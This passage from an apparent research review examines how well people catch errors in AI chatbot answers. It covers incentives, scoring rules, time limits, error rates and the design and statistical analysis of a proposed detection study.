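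In a second survey, participants saw models' outputs and judged whether each was correct, incorrect or avoided the question, or said they were unsure. The researchers looked for a range of easy questions in which people rarely mistook a wrong answer for a right one. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, and explain that answers to both are generally straightforward to check.

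The models made more errors on harder questions, but participants did not reject more of the answers to those questions. They could recognise which questions were hard but made too little use of this as a reason to doubt the answers. Most participants were non-experts, and specialists might have done better on the science questions.

Zhou and colleagues also found a change in how models fail. Early models often produced text that did not answer the question, which is easy to notice. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but when they failed, they usually gave a plausible wrong answer. None of these models is current, but the same change can affect any comparison between an older model and a newer one.

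### When the errors change and the people don't

Suppose evaluators catch 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If 60% of a model's errors are obvious, the catch rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. If only 10% of a newer model's errors are obvious, the catch rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. The rate falls by more than half even though the evaluators are just as good at catching each kind of error.

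Users may still be better off with the newer model. Suppose the older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and the newer one makes 40, 4 obvious and 36 subtle. Evaluators miss 44 of the older model's errors and about 30 of the newer one's. A reader who saw only the catch rate, which fell from 56% to about 25%, would conclude that people had become much worse at noticing errors, even though the number they missed fell by about a third.

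Reporting separate catch rates for obvious and subtle errors would show what had happened, but researchers need to sort the errors without looking at whether the evaluators caught them, because otherwise "obvious" would just mean "caught". They could ask a separate group to rate the errors, or measure how long experts take to confirm each one.

Researchers can also shift the kinds of errors that participants see when they choose questions. Many keep only questions that models often get wrong, as Shi and colleagues did when they screened data sets. This provides more errors to study, but they may be subtler than the errors users usually encounter, or more obvious if the model fails on questions that people find easy.

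Selecting only the questions a model appears to get wrong also increases the share with incorrect reference labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled, and a model answers 95% of all the questions correctly. It makes 49 real errors on the other 980 questions. It also answers 19 of the mislabelled questions correctly, but the researchers count these answers as errors. If they keep only the 68 apparent failures, 19 of them, or 28%, are right answers. An evaluator who judged them all perfectly would have a catch rate of 72%. This problem grows as models improve. With a model that is right only 60% of the time, right answers would make up about 3% of the apparent failures.

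The number of options also matters. Researchers often cut a four-option question to two by keeping the right answer and one wrong answer, as Recchia's team did with the law and medical questions. Suppose someone can rule out two absurd options but can't choose between the other two. With four options they are right 50% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. If the researchers keep the most tempting wrong answer, the person is still right 50% of the time, but this is now no better than guessing. If the researchers keep an absurd answer instead, the person is right every time.

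Reducing the number of options also changes which errors the model can make. If the only wrong option left is the most tempting one, every error will be tempting, which should lower the catch rate. But errors also become easier to correct, because someone who rejects the model's answer has only one other option, rather than the three that remain in a four-option question. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected the model's answer to a four-option question chose the right one only a third of the time.

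Wen and colleagues compared how often people accepted wrong answers from two versions of their model. They used only questions that both versions got wrong, so that differences between the questions could not explain the result. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out every error that only one version made.

Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a newer one gets 10 wrong, including 8 that the older model also got wrong. On those 8, evaluators catch 3 of the older model's errors and 2 of the newer one's, so the catch rate falls from 38% to 25%. Over all 100 questions, they catch 24 of the older model's errors and 3 of the newer one's, leaving 16 and 7 uncaught. The two versions of Wen's model were about equally accurate, so counting only questions that both got wrong probably hides less in that study than it would with models of very different ability.

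## Pay, feedback and time limits

An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer may have checked it and missed the error, or may not have checked it at all. Both count as missed errors, but the first evaluator needs more knowledge or better tools, while the second may only need a reason to check.

Pay partly determines whether it is worthwhile for evaluators to check an answer. Suppose a share p of the answers is wrong, a check exposes an error with probability h, and each correct judgment earns a bonus b. If checking never makes the evaluator reject a right answer, it raises their average pay by p × h × b. With half of the answers wrong, a success rate of 80% and a bonus of 20 cents, a check is worth 8 cents. If it takes 30 seconds and the evaluator values their time at $12 an hour, it costs them 10 cents, so they would do better to accept the answer without checking. If they believed that only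 one answer in ten was wrong, the check would be worth 1.6 cents. Few people make this calculation, and many check answers out of curiosity or pride. But someone who could find an error may still not look for it if the reward is small, errors seem rare or the check seems unlikely to succeed.

### A chatbot that was right or wrong at random

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied answers that people can check by thinking for a minute. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

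Each puzzle came with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, that participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The three experiments and a small online repeat of the first involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total.

Study 1 tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The paper's abstract gives the differences from the group without a chatbot as +25 and −15 points, although the second is −14.3 points by these figures.

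Both changes are averages over all trials, including those on which participants never opened the chatbot. They opened it on 54% of the puzzles when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. If people who left it closed did as well as those who had no chatbot, people who read a wrong answer solved about 19% of the puzzles. That is a fall of 27 points from the group without a chatbot, nearly twice the published fall. The estimate is rough because people chose whether to open the chatbot, and those who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less often.

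The choice of denominator has the opposite effect on the acceptance rate. Participants who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answer 79.8% of the time, but that comes to only 42% of all trials where the chatbot was set to be wrong.

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant. This is a good reason to make the chatbot optional, since people can avoid its mistakes by leaving it closed. But those who open it are self-selected, so their acceptance rate may not apply to everyone else.

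Participants with the chatbot also rated their overall confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for those without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of puzzles with wrong advice increased. Most of them apparently did not notice how unreliable the chatbot was.

### Twenty cents and immediate feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned immediately after each response whether it was correct. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone solved one puzzle, at a random point in the test, without the chatbot.

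| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice, if opened | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, if opened | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Secondary reports correctly say that rejection of wrong advice rose from 20% to 42% (20.0% and 42.3% before rounding), but these figures cover only the trials on which the chatbot was wrong and the participant opened it. Judging by the standard errors, each percentage is based on about 400 trials. Rejecting the advice did not always lead to the right answer. With the bonus and feedback, participants who opened the chatbot when it was wrong gave the right answer about 37% of the time and a different wrong answer about 5% of the time.

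Participants also followed right advice more often, so they did not simply become more suspicious. If following the advice counts as acceptance, d-prime rose from 0.31 to 1.22, while the acceptance threshold moved only slightly. Few remedies in other experiments improved discrimination as much.

However, the bonus and feedback made people much better at solving puzzles, and someone who has solved a puzzle can reject a wrong answer without examining the chatbot's reasoning. On the puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2% of people with the bonus and feedback answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of those without. When the chatbot was wrong, these rates were 45.5% and 30.7%, which are proportional drops of 29% and 28%. This comparison includes people who never opened the chatbot, and it suggests that wrong advice did proportionally as much damage with the bonus and feedback as without them. Each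 person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

The same figures help distinguish people who couldn't solve the puzzle from people who chose not to check. In the group without a bonus or feedback, about 12 people in 100 could have solved the puzzle alone but got it wrong when a faulty chatbot was available. They either didn't try or gave up the right answer because of the chatbot. Another 58 would have got it wrong even without the chatbot. But the other group's higher score shows that some of those 58 could have solved the puzzle with more effort or after some feedback, so a low score without a bonus is a poor measure of what people can do.

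Differences between participants also suggest that ability and inclination matter. Across the three experiments, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test and people who said they enjoy effortful thinking were more likely to correct a wrong chatbot than to follow it.

Study 3 cannot separate the effects of pay and feedback, because one group received both and the other received neither. The bonus could work only by making people try harder. Feedback could do that too, but it also taught people that the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, and that the chatbot is often wrong too. People could have used those lessons on the next puzzle even if they didn't care about the 20 cents.

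Benjamin Enke and colleagues found in 2021 that financial incentives made people spend longer on simple decisions but reduced their biases only slightly, which suggests that feedback may have caused much of the effect. In the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, however, money alone roughly doubled the share of correct answers when advice appeared on the screen.

The bonus and feedback could also multiply each other's effects. Suppose participants first believe that the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, then learn from feedback that it is wrong half the time. With the same 80% chance that a check succeeds, the bonus alone makes checking worth 1.6 cents, feedback alone makes it worth nothing in money, and the two together make it worth 8 cents. Researchers would need four groups (neither, bonus only, feedback only, and both) to measure this. They could also compare people's answers to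 the first puzzle, since nobody has received feedback by then.

### Larger bonuses with little effect

In Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues, people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban. Everyone was eligible for a £6 bonus, but only half the participants knew about it, and knowing had no significant effect on accuracy or on confidence in the model's answers. The bonus did not reward correct answers, so this result doesn't show whether paying for accuracy helps. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversations as examples and told it to imitate the participant's way of questioning. The participant earned the bonus if this made the model at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 other questions.

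A participant could judge all four questions correctly and still earn nothing if, for example, they noticed contradictions in a way the model could not copy. Participants also had no way to find out which strategies it could copy. Nobody earned the bonus. One person came very close, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9% after unusually long conversations that prompted the model to reconsider its answers. That result may have come from giving the model more steps to correct itself rather than from clever questioning.

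The null result is also consistent with a small effect. Each half of the sample gave about 384 answers, so the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is at least six percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a gain as large as the one in Shaw and Nave's Study 3, where accuracy when the chatbot was available was nearly 14 points higher with the bonus and feedback. It could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

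Study 2 of the same project, in which freelancers researched each question online, did reward correct answers with a bonus. The first wave of 67 participants earned $17.50 per question whatever they answered. The second wave of 39 earned the same fee plus $15 for each correct answer. Among people who worked without the research questions written by GPT-4, accuracy was 74% in both waves. Among those who received the research questions, it was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second. Even when offered the $15 bonus, people became more confident in the model's wrong answers after their research.

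This is stronger evidence against a simple lack of motivation, since $15 is 75 times the bonus that Shaw and Nave paid. But the researchers did not assign people to the two waves at random, and they changed the instructions as well as the pay. The freelancers may also have been trying hard already. They had first completed a small version of the task, and the researchers invited only people who had seemed committed and cooperative.

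The tasks may explain much of the contrast. A person who thinks for another minute about the bat-and-ball problem has a good chance of finding the mistake. Someone without legal training may search for 20 minutes and still not know which of two readings of a contract is correct. A large bonus adds little to p × h × b when h, the chance that a check succeeds, is close to zero.

Researchers can also deal with low effort by screening their evaluators. Wen and colleagues trained 45 readers and kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. They also trained 20 programmers and kept the 10 who neither cheated nor tested programs carelessly. This screening makes laziness a less likely explanation for the errors these evaluators missed, but the results may not apply to unscreened raters.

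### Paying for honest confidence

Many experiments ask evaluators how confident they are, and the answers are useful only if evaluators report what they believe. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which evaluators earn the most, on average, by reporting their true confidence.

Some reasonable-looking rules do not have this property. Suppose an evaluator believes that an answer is right with probability q and reports a confidence of r. One rule pays r dollars if the answer is right and 1 − r dollars if it is wrong. The average payment is then:

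qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r

This rises with r whenever q is above 50%. Someone who is 60% sure should therefore report 100%.

A quadratic rule prevents this by making the penalty depend on the square of the error. It starts from a fixed amount A and subtracts B(1 − r)² if the answer is right or Br² if it is wrong. The average payment is:

A − B[q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²]

Multiplying out the bracket gives q − 2qr + r², which is the same as (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The average payment is therefore:

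A − Bq(1 − q) − B(r − q)²

The evaluator's report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals q and lowers the payment otherwise, so an honest report earns the most.

For example, let A be $9 and B be $8. Someone who is 60% sure earns $7.08 on average by reporting 60%, but only $5.80 by reporting 100%. Reporting 50% earns $7.00, so a small inaccuracy costs only 8 cents and people have little reason to be precise. The rule also relies on people caring only about their average pay. Someone who dislikes risk may report a figure closer to 50% because that brings the two possible payments closer together.

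Researchers also use the squared error to grade confidence when it does not affect pay, and call the result a Brier score. In Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues, people who had read arguments for both options had a worse average score than the others (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better), although they were right slightly more often. They were less confident in the model's guesses, most of which were right.

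Wen and colleagues paid their programmers by a different rule. In the table, q is the chance that the evaluator's verdict on whether a program works is correct.

| Reported confidence in the verdict | Pay if correct | Pay if incorrect | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8q |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2q |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 |

Reporting 100% pays better than reporting 75% whenever q exceeds one sixth (1 + 8q > 2 + 2q), and better than "unsure" whenever q exceeds one eighth. An evaluator can always choose the verdict that seems more likely, so q should never be below one half, and full confidence therefore always pays best. An evaluator with no idea whether the program works would earn an average of $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by reporting 75%, and $2 by admitting to being unsure.

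Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged the "unsure" option. They state that their scoring method is "not a proper scoring rule" and warn readers not to treat the reported confidence levels as true probabilities. On the reading questions, pay depended only on whether the judgment was correct, so evaluators had no financial reason to distinguish between 75% and 100% confidence.

The programmers do not seem to have fully exploited the rule. After the model's training, they accepted more of its faulty programs, but mainly with 75% confidence instead of 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call a program free of bugs. Someone who really was 75% sure and said so gave up half their expected pay, $3.50 instead of $7. The confidence reports therefore probably contain some honest information, but nobody can tell how much, so an AUC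 calculated from them would be hard to interpret.

The simple verdicts are more trustworthy, because evaluators still earned most by choosing the verdict they thought more likely. But discouraging "unsure" can raise the acceptance rate, since the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. Suppose evaluators are undecided about 20 of 100 faulty programs. If they answer "unsure" each time, the researchers record 20 rejections. If they guess because of the pay, and half the guesses are that the program works, acceptance of faulty programs rises by 10 percentage points. The same rule applied before and after the model's training, so it cannot by itself explain why acceptance rose.

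Replacing Wen's rule with the quadratic one would weaken the incentive to check the program unless the researchers paid more. With A at $9 and B at $8, the highest and lowest payments stay at $9 and $1, but an evaluator who reports 50% without reading the program earns $7. Finding out for certain whether it works then adds only $2, compared with $4 under Wen's rule, where an evaluator who hasn't read it can do no better than $5. To get honest reports and reward that effort equally under the quadratic rule, the researchers would have to double B, for example by paying $17 for a confident correct verdict, $13 for "unsure" and $1 for a confident mistake.

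### From thirty seconds to twenty minutes

The time available affects whether a check can succeed. It varies greatly between experiments, and some reported times are limits while others are how long people chose to take.

| Experiment | Time per question | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | 30 seconds | Limit for one group |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 3 minutes | Limit, used in full |
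| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | About 7 minutes | Typical time taken |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 minutes | Limit, with about 9 minutes used |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | About 20 minutes | Suggested time for online research |

Of these experiments, only Shaw and Nave's Study 2 assigned the time limit at random. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others, where the fall was about as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Time pressure therefore made people worse at the puzzles without clearly making them more vulnerable to wrong advice. However, when participants opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they corrected it less often under time pressure, giving the right answer about 18% of the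 time without a limit and 6% with one.

Under time pressure, people who opened the chatbot followed wrong advice more often than right advice (72% versus 67%). Without a limit, they followed wrong advice 75% of the time and right advice 80% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as incorrect if time ran out, so some people may have read the right answer but failed to enter it in time. A short limit can therefore make people look worse at judging advice when they were only slow to enter their answers. The difference between the two groups' patterns was not statistically significant.

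When evaluators use all the time allowed, the recorded time does not show how long they needed. The readers in the study by Wen and colleagues used all three minutes both before and after the model's training, which suggests equal effort but does not show that the two versions' answers were equally quick to check. If one argument takes four minutes to check and another takes eight, the recorded time under a three-minute limit is three minutes for both. At about 240 words a minute, a reader can cover only about 700 words in three minutes, a small part of a passage several thousand words long.

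The programmers also came close to their ten-minute limit, averaging 558 seconds with the trained model. If everyone who finished early took five minutes, 86% of these evaluations would have lasted the full ten minutes.

The time limit can also change the apparent size of the difference between two models. Suppose evaluators find errors at a steady rate, so the share found after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time to find one. Let T be three minutes for an older model and six for a newer one.

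| Time limit | Older model's errors caught | Newer model's errors caught | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| 3 minutes | 63% | 39% | 24 points |
| 12 minutes | 98% | 86% | 12 points |

The newer model's errors take twice as long to find in every row, but the difference in catch rates is largest at three minutes. If real evaluators behaved like this, a study with a short or long time limit would report a much smaller effect than a study with a limit in between. Real errors may not follow the formula, because a particular evaluator can't find some errors no matter how long they look. The catch rate for those errors would level off well below 100%.

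A short time limit suits some purposes. Wen and colleagues note that companies train and evaluate models with ratings from anonymous users, who often spend only about a minute on each judgment. Three minutes is generous by that standard. But a result from a three-minute limit is weak evidence of how well an editor or a lawyer would find errors with an afternoon to spend on a document.

More time and outside sources do help to some extent. In Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues, people who weren't given the extra research questions put roughly twice the odds on the right answer after researching online as they had after reading the model's answer. That is like going from 65% confidence to 80%. Part of the change may reflect growing trust in the model. Three quarters of its answers were right, so anyone who became surer of all of them would also give the right answers higher odds on average.

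The researchers told participants in the second wave that they could take more than 20 minutes, but few did, even though each correct answer paid $15. Some may have run out of useful places to look, while others may have felt sure enough of their answer to stop. More time would not have helped either group without a new lead or a reason to doubt their answer.

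## Planning a study that could settle the disagreement

When two detection experiments disagree, they usually differ in the kind of error, the error rate and the pay, so nobody can tell which difference caused the disagreement. A single study that varied each of these independently could separate their effects. Its designers would first have to decide what they want to estimate, because a design choice that suits one purpose can ruin a study with another.

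### What to estimate

To estimate the harm a model's errors do in ordinary use, researchers need natural errors at their usual rate, in answers to questions people really asked. They shouldn't warn participants, pay them for accuracy, or forbid a web search that people would make at home. The result, such as the number of wrong answers people act on per 1,000 answers, applies only to that model and those users.

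To measure how well people can detect errors at their best, a study should use evaluators who know the subject, expect errors, have time and tools for checking, and earn more when they are right. Half of the answers can be wrong, because the aim is to measure how well evaluators tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If they catch 70% of the errors under these conditions, we still learn little about how many someone would catch when asking a chatbot a question while cooking.

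To test an aid, such as links to sources, researchers assign it at random and show the same right and wrong answers with and without it. The catch rate can be unrealistic as long as it isn't close to 0% or 100%, since only the change in it matters. But that change may depend on the setting. An aid that works by reminding people to check may do nothing for evaluators who already check because they are paid to.

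A study that could settle the disagreement has to cover both ordinary and favourable conditions, because pessimists write mostly about harm, while optimists write mostly about people's ability to detect errors.

### Twelve groups of evaluators

Twelve groups would cover every combination of two kinds of error (natural and planted), three error rates (5%, 25% and 50%) and two payment conditions (with and without a reward for accuracy). Each evaluator would judge 40 answers, accepting or rejecting each one and estimating the probability that it is right.

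Each error rate should be tested on a different group of evaluators, because someone who has just seen a set in which half the answers were wrong will probably stay suspicious in the next round. Natural and planted errors should also go to separate groups, since one clumsy planted error could put evaluators on guard against the natural ones.

The two kinds of error must be comparable in everything except their origin. One way to do this is to ask the model each question 20 times and keep the questions it answers correctly only some of the time. Each of these questions then has a correct answer and a natural error. The researchers edit the correct answer to make a planted error, and drop the question if the lengths of the three versions differ by more than, say, 10%. All three versions then have the same topic and apparent difficulty.

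This method leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, and its most convincing mistakes may be on those questions. The researchers could add some of them, with correct answers from a better model, and analyse them separately.

All twelve groups learn their true error rate and how the researchers will score them, but get no feedback. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) shows why this information matters with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they see its confidence, but they don't know how often flights are late. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the best choice, so the researchers would have no basis for calling any choice over-reliance. The paper recommends a scoring rule even when no money depends on it, so the unrewarded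 groups could collect points under the same proper scoring rule that determines the other groups' pay.

Ordinary users don't get a stated error rate, points or a warning. A thirteenth group should therefore see natural errors at the 5% rate under the same conditions, and say afterwards how many errors they had expected.

Finally, a control group answers the same questions without the model. If 30% of them answer correctly, but evaluators reject only 7% of the model's wrong answers to those questions, then at least 23% of evaluators accepted a mistake they could have avoided on their own.

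### What each side should predict

The results can count against a view only if its supporters commit to their predictions beforehand. Suppose evaluators reject 5% of the right answers when 5% of all answers are wrong, 10% when a quarter are wrong, and 30% when half are. Both sides could accept this result, because they disagree about how many wrong answers evaluators reject under the same conditions.

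Optimists believe that people already have useful doubts and differ mainly in when they act on them, so they might predict a d-prime of 0.8 in every group. Pessimists believe that people seldom examine a fluent answer without a special reason, so they might predict 0.2 for both kinds of error when there is no reward. Because a reward would make people look harder, pessimists might expect it to raise d-prime to 0.8 for planted errors but only to 0.4 for natural ones, which the model wrote as fluently as its correct answers.

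The predicted catch rate is Φ(z(false rejection rate) + d′), which gives these figures:

| Share of answers wrong | Optimists, all groups | Pessimists, no reward, either kind of error | Pessimists, reward, natural errors | Pessimists, reward, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 32% | 14% | 19% | 32% |
| 50% | 61% | 37% | 45% | 61% |

Even the optimists expect people to accept four out of five wrong answers at the 5% error rate, and the pessimists expect people with a reward to catch nearly half of the natural errors at the 50% rate. Someone who saw only one of these results could easily think it supported the wrong side.

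A study that plants errors and rewards people for catching them can't settle the disagreement, because both sides predict the same catch rates under these conditions. One group in Shaw and Nave's third study worked under these conditions, with a bonus and feedback, so its high d-prime is compatible with either view. Its d-prime was higher than that of the group that got neither, and this difference fits the pessimists' predictions better, although feedback may have caused much of it.

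The condition with natural errors and no reward is the most informative. If evaluators caught about 20% of the errors when 5% of answers were wrong and 60% when 50% were wrong, while rejecting no more right answers than expected, the pessimists would be wrong about what people notice unprompted. It would count against the optimists if evaluators who knew that half of the answers were wrong rejected right and wrong answers to the same question almost equally often, or if people could detect planted errors but not natural ones.

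Either side may object to these numbers. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read GPT-3.5's usual explanations had a d-prime of only about 0.32. An optimist who considers that useful should say so before the study begins. The two sides would then disagree only about what counts as useful, which no experiment can settle.

### How many people and how many mistakes

The groups with a 5% error rate are the hardest to plan. If 100 evaluators judge 40 answers each, they make 4,000 judgments, but only 200 involve wrong answers. For a catch rate of 40%, the simple standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points.

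This formula assumes that the 200 judgments are independent. Suppose they cover only ten wrong answers, with 20 judgments of each. Some mistakes are glaring and others almost invisible, so the 20 verdicts on any one mistake will tend to agree. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from such differences between the wrong answers. If it is 0.2, the variance of the catch rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

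1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 4.8, which raises it to about 7.6 percentage points. The 200 judgments carry as much information as 42 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 55%.

Recruiting more people does little to fix this. In the table, the catch rate stays at 40%, the correlation at 0.2 and the error rate at 5%.

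| Evaluators | Different wrong answers | Judgments of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 7.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2.4 points |

Using ten times as many wrong answers would halve the standard error, while using ten times as many evaluators would reduce it by less than a percentage point. With 100 wrong answers, 100 evaluators per group are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 7% from one of 20%. Distinguishing 7% from 11%, the effect pessimists predict a reward would have on natural errors, would take four or five times as many evaluators. The twelve groups of 100 would make 48,000 judgments, which would cost $9,600 before bonuses at a minute each and $12 an hour. Finding and labelling the natural errors could easily cost more.

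Evaluators vary, just as mistakes do. At the 5% rate, each evaluator sees only two wrong answers, so one unusually suspicious person has little influence. At 50%, each sees 20, and the same person's verdicts are likely to be correlated. If that correlation is 0.1 and the group judges 100 different wrong answers, raising the error rate from 5% to 50% gives ten times as many judgments of wrong answers but lowers the standard error only from 3.9 points to 2.8.

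### Random effects for people and for questions

The analysis has to allow for both kinds of variation. A random effect treats the people in a study, or the questions, as a sample from a larger population, so the margin of error covers others that the researchers might have drawn. The effects are crossed because each person judges many questions and many people judge each question. A simple model is:

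z(probability of rejection) = a + d × wrong + person + question

Here "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so *a* sets the false rejection rate and *d* is d-prime. The person and question terms account for differences in how often each person rejects answers and how often answers to each question are rejected. A fuller model also lets *d* vary, since some people are better at telling wrong answers from right ones and some mistakes are easier to see.

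Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that ignoring variation between items can produce many false positives. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), 532 people gave 8,618 ratings of 18 scientific claims. The ratings varied substantially between people. They varied less between claims, but still enough to justify a random effect for each claim.

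These models need plenty of data. Recchia and colleagues registered models with random effects for people and questions in their first study, but each participant answered only four questions, and each of the 192 questions went to about four people. Some of the models did not produce stable estimates, so the researchers also reported simpler ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests starting with the simple terms for each person and item, then adding varying effects where the design calls for them, as long as the model can still be fitted.

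Comparing two groups is easier than estimating one catch rate if both groups judge the same answers, because differences in the answers' difficulty cancel out. But the effect can also vary from question to question. Suppose a reward raises the catch rate by 7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. With only six questions, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 10/√6, or about 4.1 points, however many people take part.

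In their film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues calculated that they needed 648 people for a 95% chance of detecting a small interaction, and they recruited more than that for each of Studies 2 to 4. But they analysed each person's average over the same six questions, so the results show how other people would probably answer those questions and are weak evidence about other questions. The drop in "I don't know" answers was so large that it would probably appear with other films too. Money increased correct answers among people with advice by between 5.5 and 7.3 points, but that result is less secure, and repeating the experiment with the same questions wouldn't make it more secure.

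### Why reweighting fails

Wrong answers are so scarce at a 5% error rate that researchers may want to run the whole study at 50% and adjust the results afterwards. Suppose they do, and the evaluators catch 61% of wrong answers and reject 30% of right ones, as the optimists predict. Applying these rates to 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the researchers would estimate about 20 missed errors and 285 rejected right answers.

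Evaluators who worked on a set where 5% of the answers were wrong would need to be more doubtful of an answer before rejecting it. According to the same predictions, they would catch only 20% of the wrong answers and reject 5% of the right ones, leaving 40 missed errors and about 48 rejected right answers. The adjusted figures would understate the missed errors by half and overstate the rejected right answers sixfold.

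Reweighting changes the numbers of right and wrong answers but assumes that people would still treat each kind the same way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to estimate a model's accuracy from an AI judge's verdicts. The correction requires that the examples used to measure the judge's error rates represent the right and wrong answers it will later see. A person's error rates generally won't carry over to a different mix of right and wrong answers, but an AI judge's may if it reads each answer in a fresh conversation, because it then can't learn how common errors are.

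Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that the proportion of positive cases people see affects their judgments. In a field experiment, 290 users of a medical labelling app looked for cancerous blood cells in a mix of images with and without feedback. Cancer appeared in 20% of the images without feedback for all users, and in either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, depending on the user's group. Users in the 50% group missed fewer cancers in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms there. Test items can therefore change how people judge the material around them.

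One remedy is to plant very few errors among many ordinary answers. Adding two to a set of 100 answers that already contains five natural errors raises the error rate only from 5% to about 7%, so the threshold should barely move. Evaluators also still face the boredom of reading mostly good answers. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists that problem as a subject for new experiments, because people who audit AI systems may see almost nothing but acceptable work. However, each evaluator provides only two useful judgments, and the result applies to natural errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to notice, which the comparison between natural and planted groups would test.

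Telling evaluators the error rate removes the guesswork about what they expected, but it doesn't keep their threshold fixed. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew that 10% of the cells in a block were cancerous, and they still missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Giving a false rate doesn't solve the problem either, because people who are told to expect 5% errors and keep finding more will stop believing it.

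That 51% also matters for studies that report majority votes. When each person misses more than half of the errors, a majority vote misses even more. If three people each catch 40% of errors independently, their majority vote catches only 35%.

Measuring the whole confidence curve is the most promising remedy. Researchers can use the groups with a 50% error rate to measure how the catch rate rises with the false rejection rate. They can then find the threshold that people use at the 5% error rate from their judgments of right answers, since 100 evaluators provide 3,800 of these judgments. If those evaluators reject 5% of right answers and d-prime is 0.8, the curve predicts a catch rate of 20%.

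The field experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that confidence ratings contain information that yes-or-no verdicts leave out. When the feedback images had the same 20% cancer rate as the others, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancers. The combined probability ratings of nine people, after a statistical correction based on the feedback images, missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

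But the curve applies at the 5% error rate only if people discriminate equally well at both error rates. Suppose evaluators at the 5% error rate skim half of the answers and accept them all, then reject 10% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones among the rest. Overall they reject 5% of right answers, so the curve predicts that they catch 20% of wrong ones, but they catch only 16%. Longer sessions could widen the gap. The study therefore still needs the 5% groups, at least to check the prediction.

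### What a paper should report

Several recent experiments registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a planned test. Recchia and colleagues registered eight hypotheses for their first study and reported that four were not supported. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of AI alerts in a time-critical task, labels its tests as registered, follow-up or additional, and marks results opposite to the prediction.

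Registration doesn't make results comparable if papers leave out the details that determine a catch rate. A detection study should report at least the following:

- The numbers of right and wrong answers that individual evaluators accepted and rejected in each condition, including how the researchers counted "unsure" and blank responses.
- The full distribution of confidence ratings, separately for right and wrong answers.
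- Which model wrote the answers, what information it had, how the researchers selected the questions, and how they planted any errors.
- Who set the reference labels, and how often they agreed.
- The true error rate, what evaluators knew about it, what rate they expected, and whether they got feedback.
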